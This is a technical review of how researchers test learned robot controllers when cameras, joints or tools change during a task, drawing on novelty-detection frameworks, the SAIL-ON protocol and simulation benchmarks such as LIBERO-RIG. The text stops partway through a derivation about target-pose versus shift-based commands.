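# Testing robots whose sensors and effectors change during a task

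## How a robot controller depends on its sensors and motors

Tests of hardware change measure whether a robot can continue a task after its sensors or effectors change. An effector is any part the robot uses to act on the world, such as an arm, gripper, leg or wheel, together with the motors that move it. A camera may go dark, a joint may seize, a leg may come off, or an experimenter may fit a new tool, sometimes while the robot is working. These tests study the robot's policy, the learned controller that maps what the robot senses (and often a written instruction) to its next actions. Most of the direct evidence dates from 2025 and 2026 and concerns robot arms and legged robots. Tests commonly remove or damage hardware but rarely add it.

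An engineer who programs a robot arm by hand can write down a model of it, including link lengths and camera positions, and edit that model when the arm changes. A learned policy usually has no such model to edit, because whatever it learned about the robot's body is spread across its weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Its training data also come mostly from robots in working order.

### The loop of sensing and acting

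Picking up a block shows how a controller depends on its sensors and motors. *robosuite* (Zhu, Wong and colleagues, 2020), a simulation toolkit, includes a standard version of this task in which a single arm has to lift a cube from a random spot on a table to above a certain height. Suppose the arm has two cameras. A scene camera beside the table shows the whole workspace, and a wrist camera on the hand shows the last few centimetres between the fingers and the block. Sensors in the joints add proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own state, such as joint angles and gripper position.

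Each pass through the loop starts when the policy receives the two images and the joint readings. The policy outputs a command, for instance to move the hand one centimetre forward and two down with the fingers open. A low-level controller, which is ordinary control code, converts the command into a torque for each joint. The motors move the arm, a finger may nudge the block, and the sensors measure the result for the next pass. An episode is one attempt at the task, from a set starting state to success, failure or the time limit.

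The loop lets the robot correct small mistakes. If the hand ends up slightly left of the block, the next images show the offset and the next command can move the hand right. This correction needs a sensor that detects the error and a motor that carries out the command, and a hardware fault can disable either. Embodiment here means the aspects of the robot's body that the policy works through: the sensors, the effectors and the link between commands and motion. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of the field, similarly describes robot intelligence as a closed loop within limits set by the body's shape, sensing and actuators.

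### The policy as a rule

In a survey of robots that choose and coordinate their own actions, Hu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Robotics*, write the policy as

$$a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid h_t, g), \qquad h_t = (o_0, a_0, \dots, a_{t-1}, o_t).$$

Here $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $g$ is the goal or instruction, and $h_t$ is the history of every observation so far and every action in between. The rule takes the whole history because one observation shows only part of the true state. For example, the hand may hide the block, and an earlier image may be the only record of where the block is.

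Many current robot arms run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. Developers start from a model that has already learned from images and text on the web, then train it further on recordings of robots doing tasks. Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, trained one such model on more than 10,000 hours of robot data. Its observation consists of two or three images, a language command and the joint angles. In their survey of these models, Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, give the usual form of the rule:

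$$\pi(A_t \mid o_t), \qquad o_t = [I_t, \ell_t, q_t],$$

where $I_t$ stands for the images, $\ell_t$ for the instruction and $q_t$ for proprioception.

Most VLAs act only on the current time step, without any history, partly because long histories take a lot of computation to process and partly because policies trained on them can learn to rely on cues that do not cause the right action. *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) likewise says that most general-purpose VLAs take a single image or a window of less than a second as input. This is a serious restriction for hardware faults, because a weak motor shows up as a difference between the motion a command should have produced and the motion that followed, and a single snapshot does not contain that difference.

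The capital $A_t$ denotes an action chunk, a short sequence of actions predicted at once. In another departure from the simple loop, the robot carries out several of these actions before the policy receives a new observation. The model of Black and colleagues predicts 50 actions at a time. *LeanWAM* (2026) uses chunks of 16 on simulated arm tasks, and the arm executes ten of them before the next prediction. Each action consists of seven numbers: three for shifting the hand, three for turning it, and one for the gripper. In *RoboQuest* (2026), a chunk holds 20 actions and lasts one second, during which no new image can influence what the robot does.

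Legged robots mostly get their policies through reinforcement learning in simulation, where the policy tries actions on a simulated robot and training strengthens those that earn reward. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) describes a policy trained this way that let the two-legged robot Cassie walk on foam, slippery ground and rough terrain in the real world, using only proprioception and with no further tuning. Simulation is also useful for studying hardware change. *Reinforcement Learning For Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024) explains in its review of four-legged robots that quantities such as motor strength are available as numbers during simulated training, but the policy has no direct access to them on the real robot.

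### The simulated task suites

Most of the arm experiments use one of three simulated suites, or a version that other researchers have modified. *LIBERO* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) has 130 tasks with written instructions, built on robosuite, each with 50 human demonstrations. Tests of VLAs generally use four sets of ten tasks, which vary the layout, objects, goal and task length. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) has 34 tabletop tasks in four related environments, and its long tests string five instructions together, such as opening a drawer and then pushing a block into it. The original *RoboCasa* (2024) had 100 tasks and 120 kitchen scenes, which *RoboCasa365* (Nasiriany, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2026) expanded to 365 tasks and 2,500 kitchens. Of the 365 tasks, 65 exercise one skill and 300 chain several.

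The results of a fault test depend partly on how hard the suite is for an undamaged robot, and the suites differ greatly in this. Kadam and Parsa list several VLAs that score 97 to 98 percent or more on LIBERO, so the fault usually causes any failure that follows it there. Nasiriany and colleagues trained four policies on their full set of practice tasks, and the best solved 43.0 percent of the single-skill tasks and 4.4 percent of chained tasks absent from training. A failure in those kitchens could easily have happened without the fault. Some studies therefore report retained success, the share of cases solved with intact hardware that are still solved after the change.

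### What a hardware change alters

Hu and colleagues describe the world outside the policy with two further functions. The transition model $T(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ takes the true state from $s$ to $s'$, and the observation model $Z(o \mid s', a)$ gives the probability of each sensor reading once the state is $s'$. This notation gives a convenient way to sort hardware changes:

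- The observations change. $Z$ is different, so the same scene produces different readings.
- The motion changes. $T$ is different, so the same command moves the robot differently.
- The available inputs or actions change. The sets from which $o$ and $a$ come gain or lose a member.

One physical event can fall under more than one of these headings, as the block-lifting arm shows.

If the wrist camera fails when the open fingers are five centimetres above the block, the joint readings are still right and the motors still respond. The scene camera still shows the table, but Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning to Act under Visual Interruptions with Vision-Language-Action Models* that a wider view may not supply the close detail that the wrist camera gave. The loss can be serious. *FoveaVLA* (2026) cites several studies in which policies were more sensitive to problems with the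 wrist view than with the external one.

The effect of a camera failure depends on what the policy receives. In a blackout it receives a black image, and in a freeze it receives the same old image repeatedly. With missing input, the form that Jiang and colleagues use, it receives no image and a flag marking the image as absent, which changes the set of inputs rather than the content of one. A freeze poses a separate problem because the old image still looks valid. It can show a hand five centimetres above a block when the hand has since moved lower.

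In a joint lock, a joint stays at one angle whatever command it gets. Suppose the elbow locks while both cameras are working. When the policy commands the hand to move two centimetres down, the low-level controller sends torques to all the joints, but the elbow does not turn, so the hand goes somewhere else. Both cameras show its position correctly. Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) stress in *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults* that the next observation then comes from a slightly wrong position, the policy acts on it, the fault distorts that action too, and the arm drifts towards states unlike those of a normal run. A motor fault therefore also changes what the policy receives from the cameras. The elbow's angle at any one moment does not reveal the lock, because it is an ordinary angle for an elbow.

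Finally, a different tool might replace the two-finger gripper. A rigid hook adds no motors or sensors, so the inputs and outputs keep their format, but the point of contact moves and the command to close the fingers does nothing. A powered wrist with an extra joint is a bigger change. In robosuite, a joint-by-joint controller expects one number per joint, so a policy trained on seven joints doesn't output the eighth number the controller needs. Hu and colleagues treat adapting to new observation and action spaces as a separate problem from transferring skill between robots, and the remedies they describe involve further training or new input and output modules.

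*LIBERO-RIG* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts faults by whether they directly change a camera image when the arm and objects stay where they are. A twisted camera mount does, while a miscalibrated command direction or noise in the reported arm pose does not. This distinction matters in practice because extra training on altered images made one VLA more robust to camera faults that resembled those alterations, but did almost nothing for faults that don't directly change the image.

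### Four responses to a change

If the robot still lifts the block after a fault, there are several possible reasons, and they mean quite different things.

A robot may still succeed after losing a part because it did not need that part. Cui and colleagues fully corrupted the arm pose reported to OpenVLA-OFT, a VLA, and its success on one LIBERO suite stayed at 97.0 percent. The model apparently located the arm from camera images. In the same benchmark, though, noise on the reported pose lowered the success rate of another VLA, X-VLA, by about five percentage points. Jiang and colleagues count a policy as robust if losing a camera does not affect it, which is reasonable for someone deciding whether to deploy the robot. But this is weak evidence that the policy can handle loss, since it may never have used that camera.

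A fixed policy may also tolerate a fault without detecting it, as X-VLA did when Cui and colleagues rotated the frame in which the arm carries out commands. Its success averaged 96.8 percent, against 97.6 percent with intact hardware, while π0.5, a strong VLA, fell from 96.9 percent to 75.1 percent. X-VLA outputs the pose that the hand should reach, whereas many VLAs output a shift from the present pose. Cui and colleagues hypothesize that a fixed target lets the arm keep correcting any remaining error, while errors in successive shifts can add up, but the two models also differ in other respects.

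Adaptation in the stricter sense means changing behaviour based on evidence gathered after the fault, which a policy can do without changing its weights. *RMA* (rapid motor adaptation, 2021) gives a walking robot a second network that reads the recent history of states and actions and estimates a short list of numbers summarising present conditions. The walking policy runs 100 times a second and takes the latest estimate, updated ten times a second, as an extra input. Both networks learn in simulation, where the correct values are available. Jo and colleagues use a similar method for robot arms, with an add-on that infers from recent joint motion which joint, if any, is faulty and adjusts the VLA's movement commands while the VLA itself stays frozen.

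Engineers can also retrain the policy on the altered robot. Kadam and Parsa describe fine-tuning, or further training, on recordings from the target robot as the default way to prepare a VLA for use. Fine-tuning can handle changes that no other method can, such as the extra wrist joint. But it requires new recordings, and there is no time to collect them if the robot's elbow locks while it is holding a block in mid-air.

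A policy that does not use the wrist camera and a policy that detects the camera's loss and switches to the scene camera could have the same success rate. Telling them apart requires further comparisons, such as running an adaptive controller with and without access to recent history.

### A change at the start and the same change midway

What the robot has to do depends on the onset, the moment in an episode when the change takes effect. A change present from the first observation tests whether the policy can operate under the new conditions, while a change midway requires it to continue from a position it reached under the old ones. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *LIBERO-MAX*, which studies scenes and camera views that change while an arm is working.

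If the block-lifting arm's elbow locks before the episode begins, it locks at its resting angle, and the policy must work with that one handicap throughout. If the elbow locks midway, it stops at whatever angle it had reached, which may work well for closing the fingers but make lifting nearly impossible. A midway fault can also be easier to handle than one at the start. Losing the wrist camera may matter little once the fingers have closed firmly on the block, because the policy needs the camera mostly before then. After a midway fault, a policy that keeps a history also has a record of how the arm moved when it was healthy, which it would lack if the fault had been present from the start.

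Action chunks add their own delay. If the wrist camera shifts just after the policy has predicted a one-second chunk, the arm may spend most of that second carrying out actions based on the old view. Zhang and colleagues count these leftover actions and let them run. Jiang and colleagues instead discard the rest of the chunk when a camera fails and query the policy immediately, which removes this delay from their tests. A real robot would avoid the delay only if something on board detected the failure and cancelled the queued actions.

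## Formal accounts of novelty and tests that conceal the change

Detecting unexpected changes is a central aim of research on open worlds, meaning settings that change in ways an agent's designers did not foresee. An agent is any system that senses and acts, and a novelty is, roughly, a change that breaks the agent's assumptions. Most of this research uses games and recorded data rather than robots, but its definitions apply to hardware faults, and it offers a method for testing agents without telling them that a change is coming.

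### Langley's kinds of change

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) describes an agent that performs well until sudden, unannounced changes make its expertise inadequate. The agent has to work out from limited experience when the change happened and how to revise its expertise to perform acceptably again. Langley divides this work among four components: one performs the task, one compares observations with expectations, one proposes causes for any mismatch, and one repairs the faulty knowledge. In his example, an underwater vehicle starts veering to the right. The cause might be a cross current, which calls for a controller that allows for currents, or a misaligned propeller, which calls for a new model of the propeller.

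He sorts changes to the environment into four kinds:

- Spatio-temporal transformations alter the space itself or conditions that vary across it, such as the strength of a current.
- Structural transformations add or remove kinds of object, or alter their attributes.
- Process transformations alter how things behave over time.
- Constraint transformations alter natural laws, or the goals and norms that agents follow.

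Changes to sensors and effectors have no separate category in Langley's account. They belong under processes, because his processes include the translation of objects into perceptions and the effects of an agent's actions, including effects on its own body. One of his examples of a process transformation is "creating blind spots". A dead camera therefore changes a perceptual process, and a locked elbow changes a control process.

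Langley hypothesizes that agents will recover less easily from changes to interactions and capabilities than from changes to objects. That would put hardware faults among the harder cases, but he offers no data and leaves the hypothesis for others to test. He also assumes that changes last, so he asks for long-term learning rather than short-term adaptation. That focus suits a robot that must work for weeks with a stiff joint better than one whose elbow locks while it is holding a block.

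### World, observation and agent

Boult, Grabowicz and colleagues (2021), in *A Unifying Framework for Formal Theories of Novelty*, argue that any list of possible transformations must be incomplete, because a world built from such a list is closed by definition. They instead define tests for deciding whether a given state is novel. Their framework separates the state of the world $w_t$, the observation $x_t$, and the agent, which turns each observation into an internal state and an action $a_t$:

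$$x_t = P_t(w_t), \qquad w_{t+1} = T(w_t, a_t).$$

The perceptual operator $P_t$ covers the sensors and any processing before the data reach the agent. Boult and colleagues place it outside the agent and let it vary with time because hardware can change. A state $\check{w}$ is a world novelty if it differs enough from everything in the agent's past:

$$\min_{w \in E_t} D_w(w, \check{w}) > \delta_w.$$

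$E_t$ is the set of world states the agent has experienced, $D_w$ measures how much two states differ for the task, and $\delta_w$ is a threshold. An observation novelty meets the same kind of test, applied to sensor output. An agent novelty occurs when the agent cannot match an observation to any state it knows, or flags the observation as novel.

If the wrist camera of the block-lifting arm blacks out above the block, the black image is unlike any earlier image, so there is an observation novelty. The table, arm and block are in a familiar arrangement, so there is no world novelty if $w$ describes only those things. Boult and colleagues call this combination a faux novelty. However, researchers using the framework choose what $w$ contains, and if they include the camera's condition, the blackout is also a world novelty. A frozen image is harder to classify because it exactly matches an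 earlier one. The measure of difference therefore has to compare sequences, which would reveal an image that stays the same while the joint readings change.

A locked joint changes $T$ instead. The nearest example in the paper is CartPole, a simulated task in which an agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. The strength of the push is part of $w$, but the agent observes only the position and speed of the cart and pole. To compare two worlds, Boult and colleagues start both from the same observed state, apply the same action, and measure the gap between the observations that follow:

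$$D_o(w, \check{w}) = \operatorname{mean}_t \left[P(T(M(w, \check{x}_t), a_t^*)) - P(T(M(\check{w}, \check{x}_t), a_t^*))\right]^2.$$

The function $M(w, x)$ sets the observable part of $w$ to $x$ and leaves the hidden part unchanged. The terms $\check{x}_t$ are the observations made in the altered world, and $a_t^*$ is the best action for the original world. For the arm, this means putting a healthy arm and one with a locked elbow in the same pose and commanding both hands to move down two centimetres. The hands end up in different places, which exposes the lock. If the command needs no movement at the elbow, the gap is zero.

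A large gap does not always hurt performance. Agents that assumed the wrong push strength kept the pole up just as well, except at extreme values, but a steady sideways force they had not allowed for lowered their performance. Boult and colleagues therefore add regret, the loss from the agent's action minus the loss from the best action available in the same world. Regret measures only avoidable loss. If the elbow locks at an angle that makes lifting impossible, the best action fails too and regret is zero, so low regret alone does not mean the robot succeeded.

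### Novelty relative to an agent

In *A Neurosymbolic Cognitive Architecture Framework for Handling Novelties in Open Worlds*, Goel, Lymperopoulos and colleagues define something as novel to an agent if the agent can neither recall it nor derive it from what it knows. They reject the idea, which they find in some earlier work, that novelty is a property of objects. A mass spectrometer, for example, may be new to a patient but familiar to the doctor who uses it.

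The framework of Boult and colleagues also defines novelty relative to an agent, since it compares each state with that agent's past. The two accounts differ in whether they judge novelty against the agent's experience or its knowledge. Suppose an engineer gives a controller a rule for locked elbows, but the robot's elbow has never locked. Boult and colleagues would count the first lock as a world novelty, because the agent has experienced nothing like it. Goel and colleagues would not count it as novel if the agent can derive what happened from the rule.

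Goel and colleagues also classify novelties by their effect on a planning agent. A prohibitive novelty leaves the agent without a working plan until it learns about the change. An obstructive novelty makes one of its action routines fail, a beneficial one allows a shorter plan, and a nuisance neither helps with the task nor prevents it. The same change can be prohibitive for one agent and a nuisance for another with different sensors or effectors. These definitions fit hardware faults awkwardly, because they treat sensors and effectors as part of the agent but novelties as aspects of the environment. A locked elbow that makes a reaching routine fail, for example, resembles an obstructive novelty but is a change in the agent. A researcher who wants to call such a fault a novelty must first specify whether the robot's body belongs to the agent or the environment.

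### The SAIL-ON protocol

The largest programme of tests was SAIL-ON, which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023. Its call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), focused on broken assumptions in an agent's "model of the external world". *Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective, reports that ten teams designed agents and six designed evaluations. A firewall kept the changes secret from the agent designers, because a team that invents its own surprises can prepare for them. The programme's final list had eight types of novelty, all described in terms of the outside world. An early list had included capabilities, which Langley matched to control processes.

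Pinto, Renz and colleagues, in *Measuring the Performance of Open-World AI Systems*, set out the procedure for this kind of test:

1. The agent trains only on ordinary instances, where an instance is one whole problem, such as a game.
2. A trial begins with more ordinary instances. The agent does not know how many there will be.
3. The evaluators introduce a change without announcing it and keep it in place for the rest of the trial.
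4. For every instance, they record the task score and the agent's estimate of the probability that a change has occurred.
5. They reset the agent before the next trial, so that it carries nothing over.

The change occurs between instances, so the agent encounters it at the start of a game and usually has many more games to learn from. By contrast, when a joint locks halfway through a lift, the robot has to continue from wherever the arm has stopped.

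The evaluators score agents separately on detecting the change and on coping with it (accommodation). A trial counts as a correct detection if the agent raises an alarm after the change and none before it. They also measure the delay before detection and the share of trials with a false alarm. Pinto and colleagues explain that ordinary measures of accuracy can mislead here. An agent that reports a change at every instance gets a balanced accuracy of 50 percent, although it never locates the change.

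Detection scores can also mislead when many trials contain a change. Musliner, Pelican and colleagues report in *OpenMIND* that false alarms raised their agent's detection score for this reason. When they removed a partly random alarm, the share of correctly detected trials and the share of false alarms both fell. A fair test therefore needs to include trials in which nothing changes and report false alarms alongside detections.

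Two ratios measure coping:

$$\text{NRP} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\beta,\text{pre}}}, \qquad \text{PTI} = \frac{P_{\alpha,\text{post}}}{P_{\alpha,\text{post}} + P_{\beta,\text{post}}}.$$

$P$ is average task performance before or after the change, $\alpha$ is the agent under test, and $\beta$ is a baseline agent with no means of adapting. A novelty reaction performance (NRP) of 1 means the agent does as well after the change as the baseline did before it. A performance task improvement (PTI) of 0.5 means the agent and the baseline do equally well after the change.

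An agent that detects changes more reliably does not always cope with them better. Goel and colleagues tested several versions of an agent on 288 changes to a Minecraft-like game, 216 of which the developers knew about in advance. The version that detected changes best did so correctly in 88.7 percent of trials but reached its goal in 61.9 percent of the altered games. Another version detected changes correctly in 84.7 percent of trials and reached its goal in 66.6 percent of the altered games. Goel and colleagues suspect that the better detector got caught in a loop, in which its exploration altered the behaviour of other characters and it then explored that behaviour as a further novelty. They ran each version through the tests only once, so the exact gap is uncertain. An agent can also cope with a change it does not detect. When a rival character began to mine diamonds first, a simpler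 version of the agent coped without detecting anything, because its usual plan already called for getting diamonds early.

### Sensors that appear and disappear in a smart home

The SAIL-ON evaluation closest to a hardware change used recorded data from four homes. Holder, Eaves and colleagues, in *Detecting and Reacting to Smart Home Novelties*, tested OTACON, an add-on that looks for unusual patterns in the data and retrains a program that labels what a resident is doing, such as cooking or sleeping. Each trial covered 200 days, with the change at a random point between days 30 and 50, and each of eight types of change had 90 trials. In one type, 5, 10 or 30 sensors that had always read zero began to work. In another, the five to seven sensors in one room went silent. The table compares these two sensor changes with the arrival of visitors.

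| Change | Correctly detected trials | Average delay in those trials | NRP | PTI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More sensors working | 16.7% | 103.0 days | 1.037 | 0.506 |
| One room's sensors silent | 16.7% | 95.2 days | 1.045 | 0.507 |
| Visitors in the home | 91.1% | 0.9 days | 0.915 | 0.602 |

OTACON missed most of the sensor changes, but its accuracy did not fall. The NRP values above 1 do not show that it improved, because its labelling program was better tuned than the baseline's from the start. The PTI values show that the baseline, which never retrained, did almost as well after the change, so the labelling task evidently did not depend much on the missing sensors. Holder and colleagues add that an agent has little reason to detect or adapt to a change that doesn't lower its performance. A more sensitive statistical test for changes in the data correctly detected the silent room in 36.7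 percent of trials, but it raised a false alarm in 63.3 percent.

This is one of the few tests that add sensors as well as remove them, though the program's input already had a place for each added sensor. It tests only perception, since the program cannot act on the home.

### Faults that strain the definitions

Suppose the wrist camera fails after the fingers have closed firmly on the block, when the policy no longer needs the camera. Langley's problem covers only changes that degrade performance, so this fault falls outside it. Boult and colleagues would call the fault managed, because regret stays near zero, and Goel and colleagues would call it a nuisance. (Boult and colleagues use "nuisance" for a large disagreement between regret calculated from the true world and regret calculated from observations.) The robot would lose points on a detection score for failing to report the fault,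 although the omission did no harm in that episode. It could do considerable harm in the next one, which is a reason to record detection even when the task succeeds.

Boult and colleagues call a novelty imperceptible when the world has changed but the agent's observations have not, as with a fault that a robot cannot sense. Whether a fault is imperceptible can depend on what the robot does. A locked elbow produces no unusual reading until the policy commands the elbow to move. Goel and colleagues had the same problem with a rival character that had become willing to trade but behaved normally unless the agent approached it. The part of their agent that monitored other characters never detected the change. A small test movement would expose the locked elbow. Musliner and colleagues gave their game-playing agent a cruder last resort, which was to try any action at all if it detected nothing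 unusual but still could not finish. This does little harm in a game but is risky for an arm holding something breakable. If no action could reveal the fault, a missed detection is not evidence about the agent's skill, and only how well the agent copes with the fault is worth scoring.

Boult and colleagues classify a single corrupted image as a faux novelty, giving the example of a transmission glitch in a familiar scene. Langley's requirement that changes last also excludes it. In a SAIL-ON trial, responding to that image with an alarm would be a false alarm, which is enough to stop the whole trial from counting as correctly detected. But one stray black image looks exactly like the first image of a permanent blackout. The robot can tell them apart by waiting for more images, but its arm may be moving in the meantime.

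These definitions and scores help decide what a hardware test should measure, including detection, false alarms, and task success with and without the change. They cannot predict how any robot will perform. SAIL-ON's main test domains were games, simple simulations such as CartPole, and recognition tasks, and in their retrospective Holder and colleagues report no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance. The detection scores also require an agent that reports when it suspects a change. A typical robot policy outputs only actions, so it would need a separate fault monitor.

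## Simulation tests with hardware altered before the task begins

In the most common test of altered hardware, researchers change the simulated robot when an episode resets, keep the change until the episode ends, and count how often the policy still completes the task. The policy does not have to report anything. In simulation, researchers can run the same task thousands of times with only a camera angle or a motor's strength changed. An early example, *RobustVLA* (2025), included a constant bias on every command to simulate worn actuators. The main example is LIBERO-RIG (October 2026), in which Cui and colleagues changed only the robot's hardware and setup.

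### Eleven properties at five severities

Cui and colleagues kept the tasks, objects and starting arrangements of the standard LIBERO suite and altered one of eleven properties at a time, each at five severities. The mount of the scene camera, for example, twists by 2 degrees at the lowest severity and 25 at the highest. Ten of the properties apply to all four sets of ten tasks and table height applies to two, which gives 210 conditions. Nine VLAs attempted 500 episodes per condition, for a total of 881,500 including the runs with nothing altered. LingBot-VA ran on only one set of tasks, so the pooled figures cover the other eight models.

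The researchers fixed the size and direction of every change beforehand, so each model was tested on the same faults from the same starting positions. No model received information about the fault. The researchers also checked that either a controller given information about the fault or at least one of the models could solve each condition.

With intact hardware, the eight models succeeded in 93.2 percent of episodes. Success fell to 91.4 percent at the first severity, then to 84.5, 76.7, 59.1 and 50.9 percent at the next four. It stayed within 5 percent of the intact rate only at the first severity. For the middle severity, Cui and colleagues give a 95 percent interval of 74.2 to 78.9 percent. This is about twelve times as wide as it would be if all 168,000 episodes at that severity were treated as independent, because episodes of the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

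The table lists what each property did at the middle severity and whether the fault directly changes a camera image.

| Property | Change at the middle severity | Visible | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scene camera position | 20° around the table, and 1.2 times nearer or farther | Yes | 44.8% |
| Scene camera angle | 10° twist | Yes | 59.6% |
| Position of the arm's base | 5 cm and 10° | Yes | 69.2% |
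| Direction of commanded movements | 10° rotation | No | 75.2% |
| Scene camera's field of view | 8° wider or narrower | Yes | 77.7% |
| Control rate | 50 commands a second instead of 20 | No | 78.6% |
| Table height | 4 cm up or down | Yes | 84.6% |
| Size of the gripper pads | 15% larger or smaller | Only close up | 84.6% |
| Wrist camera mount | 4° twist and 10 mm shift | Yes | 89.0% |
| Size of commanded movements | 20% too large or too small | No | 90.8% |
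| Arm pose reported to the policy | Noise of 10 mm and 2° | No | 93.1% |

This ranking depends on the sizes of the changes that Cui and colleagues chose, which they do not present as measurements of how real robots drift. A 20-degree swing of one camera and a 4-degree twist of another are not equivalent changes. At the highest severity, rotating the commands did the most harm, with a success rate of 27.9 percent, compared with 30.6 percent for changing the scene camera's position.

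Averages over all eleven properties also hide large differences between models. X-VLA had the highest success rate of the eight models with intact hardware but ranked sixth once faults were included, mainly because moving the scene camera cut its success rate to 29.5 percent. Twisting the wrist camera didn't affect NORA's success rate, because NORA doesn't use that camera.

Enlarging the gripper pads by 25 percent reduces the gripper's 79 mm opening by only 2 mm, so the fingers still fit around every object. Yet with the larger pads, no model put a mug in a microwave in more than 2 of its 22 attempts. The arm could still grasp the mug, but the larger pads held it less firmly and it fell on the way.

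### Why a moved camera does so much harm

A moved camera might no longer show the object the robot needs. Cui and colleagues checked for this and found a goal object out of view in about 5 percent of the episodes with altered cameras, too few to account for the losses. OpenVLA-OFT fell to 23 percent on one set of tasks at the fourth severity of camera position, even though the check found no episodes with a goal object out of view in that condition.

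*From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) offers a better explanation. Most policies receive images from the camera's point of view but output movements relative to the robot's base, so they must learn to convert between the two. The right conversion depends on where the camera is. If the camera moves around the table, reaching a block that appears left of the hand may require a movement in a different direction. The paper proposes that policies output movements relative to the camera, so that the image and the action use the same directions.

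A year before LIBERO-RIG, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had already found that cameras were a weak point. It tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change, most of them to the scene or instruction. Moving the scene camera and starting the arm in a different pose did the most harm, although a different starting pose is not strictly a hardware fault. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate fell from 97.1 percent to 59.7 percent with the camera moved and to 37.2 percent with the new starting pose. A version of the same model without the wrist camera fell from 95.3 to 16.8 percent when the scene camera moved. *LIBERO-Plus* also replaced the scene camera's images with black ones for whole episodes. Three models still succeeded in 43.6, 43.0 and 67.3 percent of episodes with the wrist view intact, but success fell almost to zero when both views were black.

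How much a controller needs its cameras also depends on what its commands do. *EmbodiedBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models that take both images and text on robot tasks, with and without the images. In navigation, where each command moves or turns the robot a little, removing the images cut the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 57.7 to 17.4 percent. In arm tasks, it fell from 28.9 to 16.2 percent. On two sets of household tasks, it barely changed, from 56.3 to 58.0 percent on one and from 59.0 to 56.0 percent on the other. A single command in those tasks might be "find an apple". The simulator handled the details and returned text about whether the command had worked, so images added little. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer ones may score quite differently, but removing a camera is still a weak test if the simulator handles most of the perception.

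### Faults that no image reveals

Four of the eleven properties in the table are invisible in a still image. For instance, when Cui and colleagues rotated the direction of commanded movements, the first image was pixel-for-pixel identical to that of the intact run. The fault affects later images only by changing where the arm ends up. A locked joint, the kind of fault Jo and colleagues studied, is also invisible in a still image.

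This division matters most for training. Fei and colleagues further trained OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 successful recordings from altered scenes. On their own benchmark, its success rate with moved cameras rose from 55.6 to 92.8 percent, but its success rate from altered starting poses rose only from 21.7 to 30.3 percent. Cui and colleagues then compared the retrained model, which they call OFT-Plus, with the original. OFT-Plus did better when they moved the scene camera (78.7 percent against the original's 59.0), twisted it (86.7 against 70.1) or changed its lens (92.2 against 87.4). With rotated commands, OFT-Plus scored 66.3 percent and the original 67.3, and on every other property the two models were within two percentage points.

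Moving the scene camera changes the image but not the correct arm movement, so a policy can learn from recordings made from many viewpoints to connect the different images to the same movement. When the commands are rotated, the correct command changes but the image does not, so a policy without a history cannot detect the fault before the arm moves and can at best correct the error afterward.

The training did not help with every visible change. A twisted wrist camera plainly alters the images, but OFT-Plus scored 72.3 percent on that change, compared with 73.0 for the original model. Fei and colleagues had varied only the scene camera in training. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small trial, in which they trained OpenVLA-OFT on demonstrations replayed with randomly placed cameras. The model improved on camera faults in the two sets of short tasks the demonstrations came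 from, but it did not improve on invisible faults or overall.

### Noise in the report and noise in the controller

In the last row of the table, the arm could still pick things up despite the noise in its pose reading because Cui and colleagues added noise only to the copy that the policy receives as input. The low-level controller, which uses the pose to work out how to carry out each command, received it without the added noise.

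OpenVLA-OFT was tested on one set of ten tasks, with the same noise added either to only the policy's copy of the controller's estimate or to the controller's own estimate. With 2 cm of noise, the model succeeded in 96.0 percent of episodes when only the policy's copy was wrong and 47.0 percent when the controller's estimate was wrong. At the next lower noise level, the figures were 97.2 and 89.0 percent. Each figure comes from 100 episodes, so small differences mean little, but the gap at 2 cm is far too large to be due to chance.

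A controller with a wrong pose estimate sends the hand to the wrong place. An error in the pose reported to the model matters much less for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies mainly on the camera images. Even under the harshest noise, its first command changed by only about 7 percent of the size of a typical command. X-VLA needs the reported pose to choose its next target, and the same noise cut its success rate from 97.6 to 77.7 percent. NORA and MolmoAct never receive the pose. On a real arm, a faulty joint sensor would usually corrupt both the controller's estimate and the pose reported to the model, so the harmless result in the table is weak evidence of how serious such a fault would be.

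Another benchmark, *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), contradicts part of this. It tested seven VLAs under 22 disturbances of images, instructions, reported arm state, commands and objects, each at three severities. Noise in the reported hand pose was the second most harmful disturbance, reducing the models' success to an average of 39.1 percent of its undisturbed level. Both studies tested the same released version of OpenVLA-OFT, which succeeded in 24.0 percent of episodes in LIBERO-MOR with noise of 3 cm and 10 degrees, but in 94.7 percent in LIBERO-RIG with noise of 5 cm and 8 degrees.

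The slightly larger rotation seems unlikely to explain such a gap. Something besides the intended disturbances may also have lowered success in LIBERO-MOR. Compressing the images so lightly that a person would barely notice cut OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 92.5 to 70.0 percent and π0.5's from 97.0 to 74.5 percent. Cui and colleagues have more direct evidence, since they measured how little the noise changed the model's commands. But the conflict remains unresolved, and the LIBERO-MOR figures are safer for comparing disturbances with each other than as absolute success rates.

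### Targets and steps

Some geometry shows why X-VLA, which outputs target poses rather than shifts, hardly suffered when Cui and colleagues rotated its commands. Suppose the target is a horizontal distance $e$ from the hand, and a calibration fault turns every movement by an angle $\theta$ about the vertical. If the arm completes the turned movement, the remaining error is

$$e' = e - R_\theta e, \qquad |e'| = 2\sin(\theta/2)\,|e|,$$

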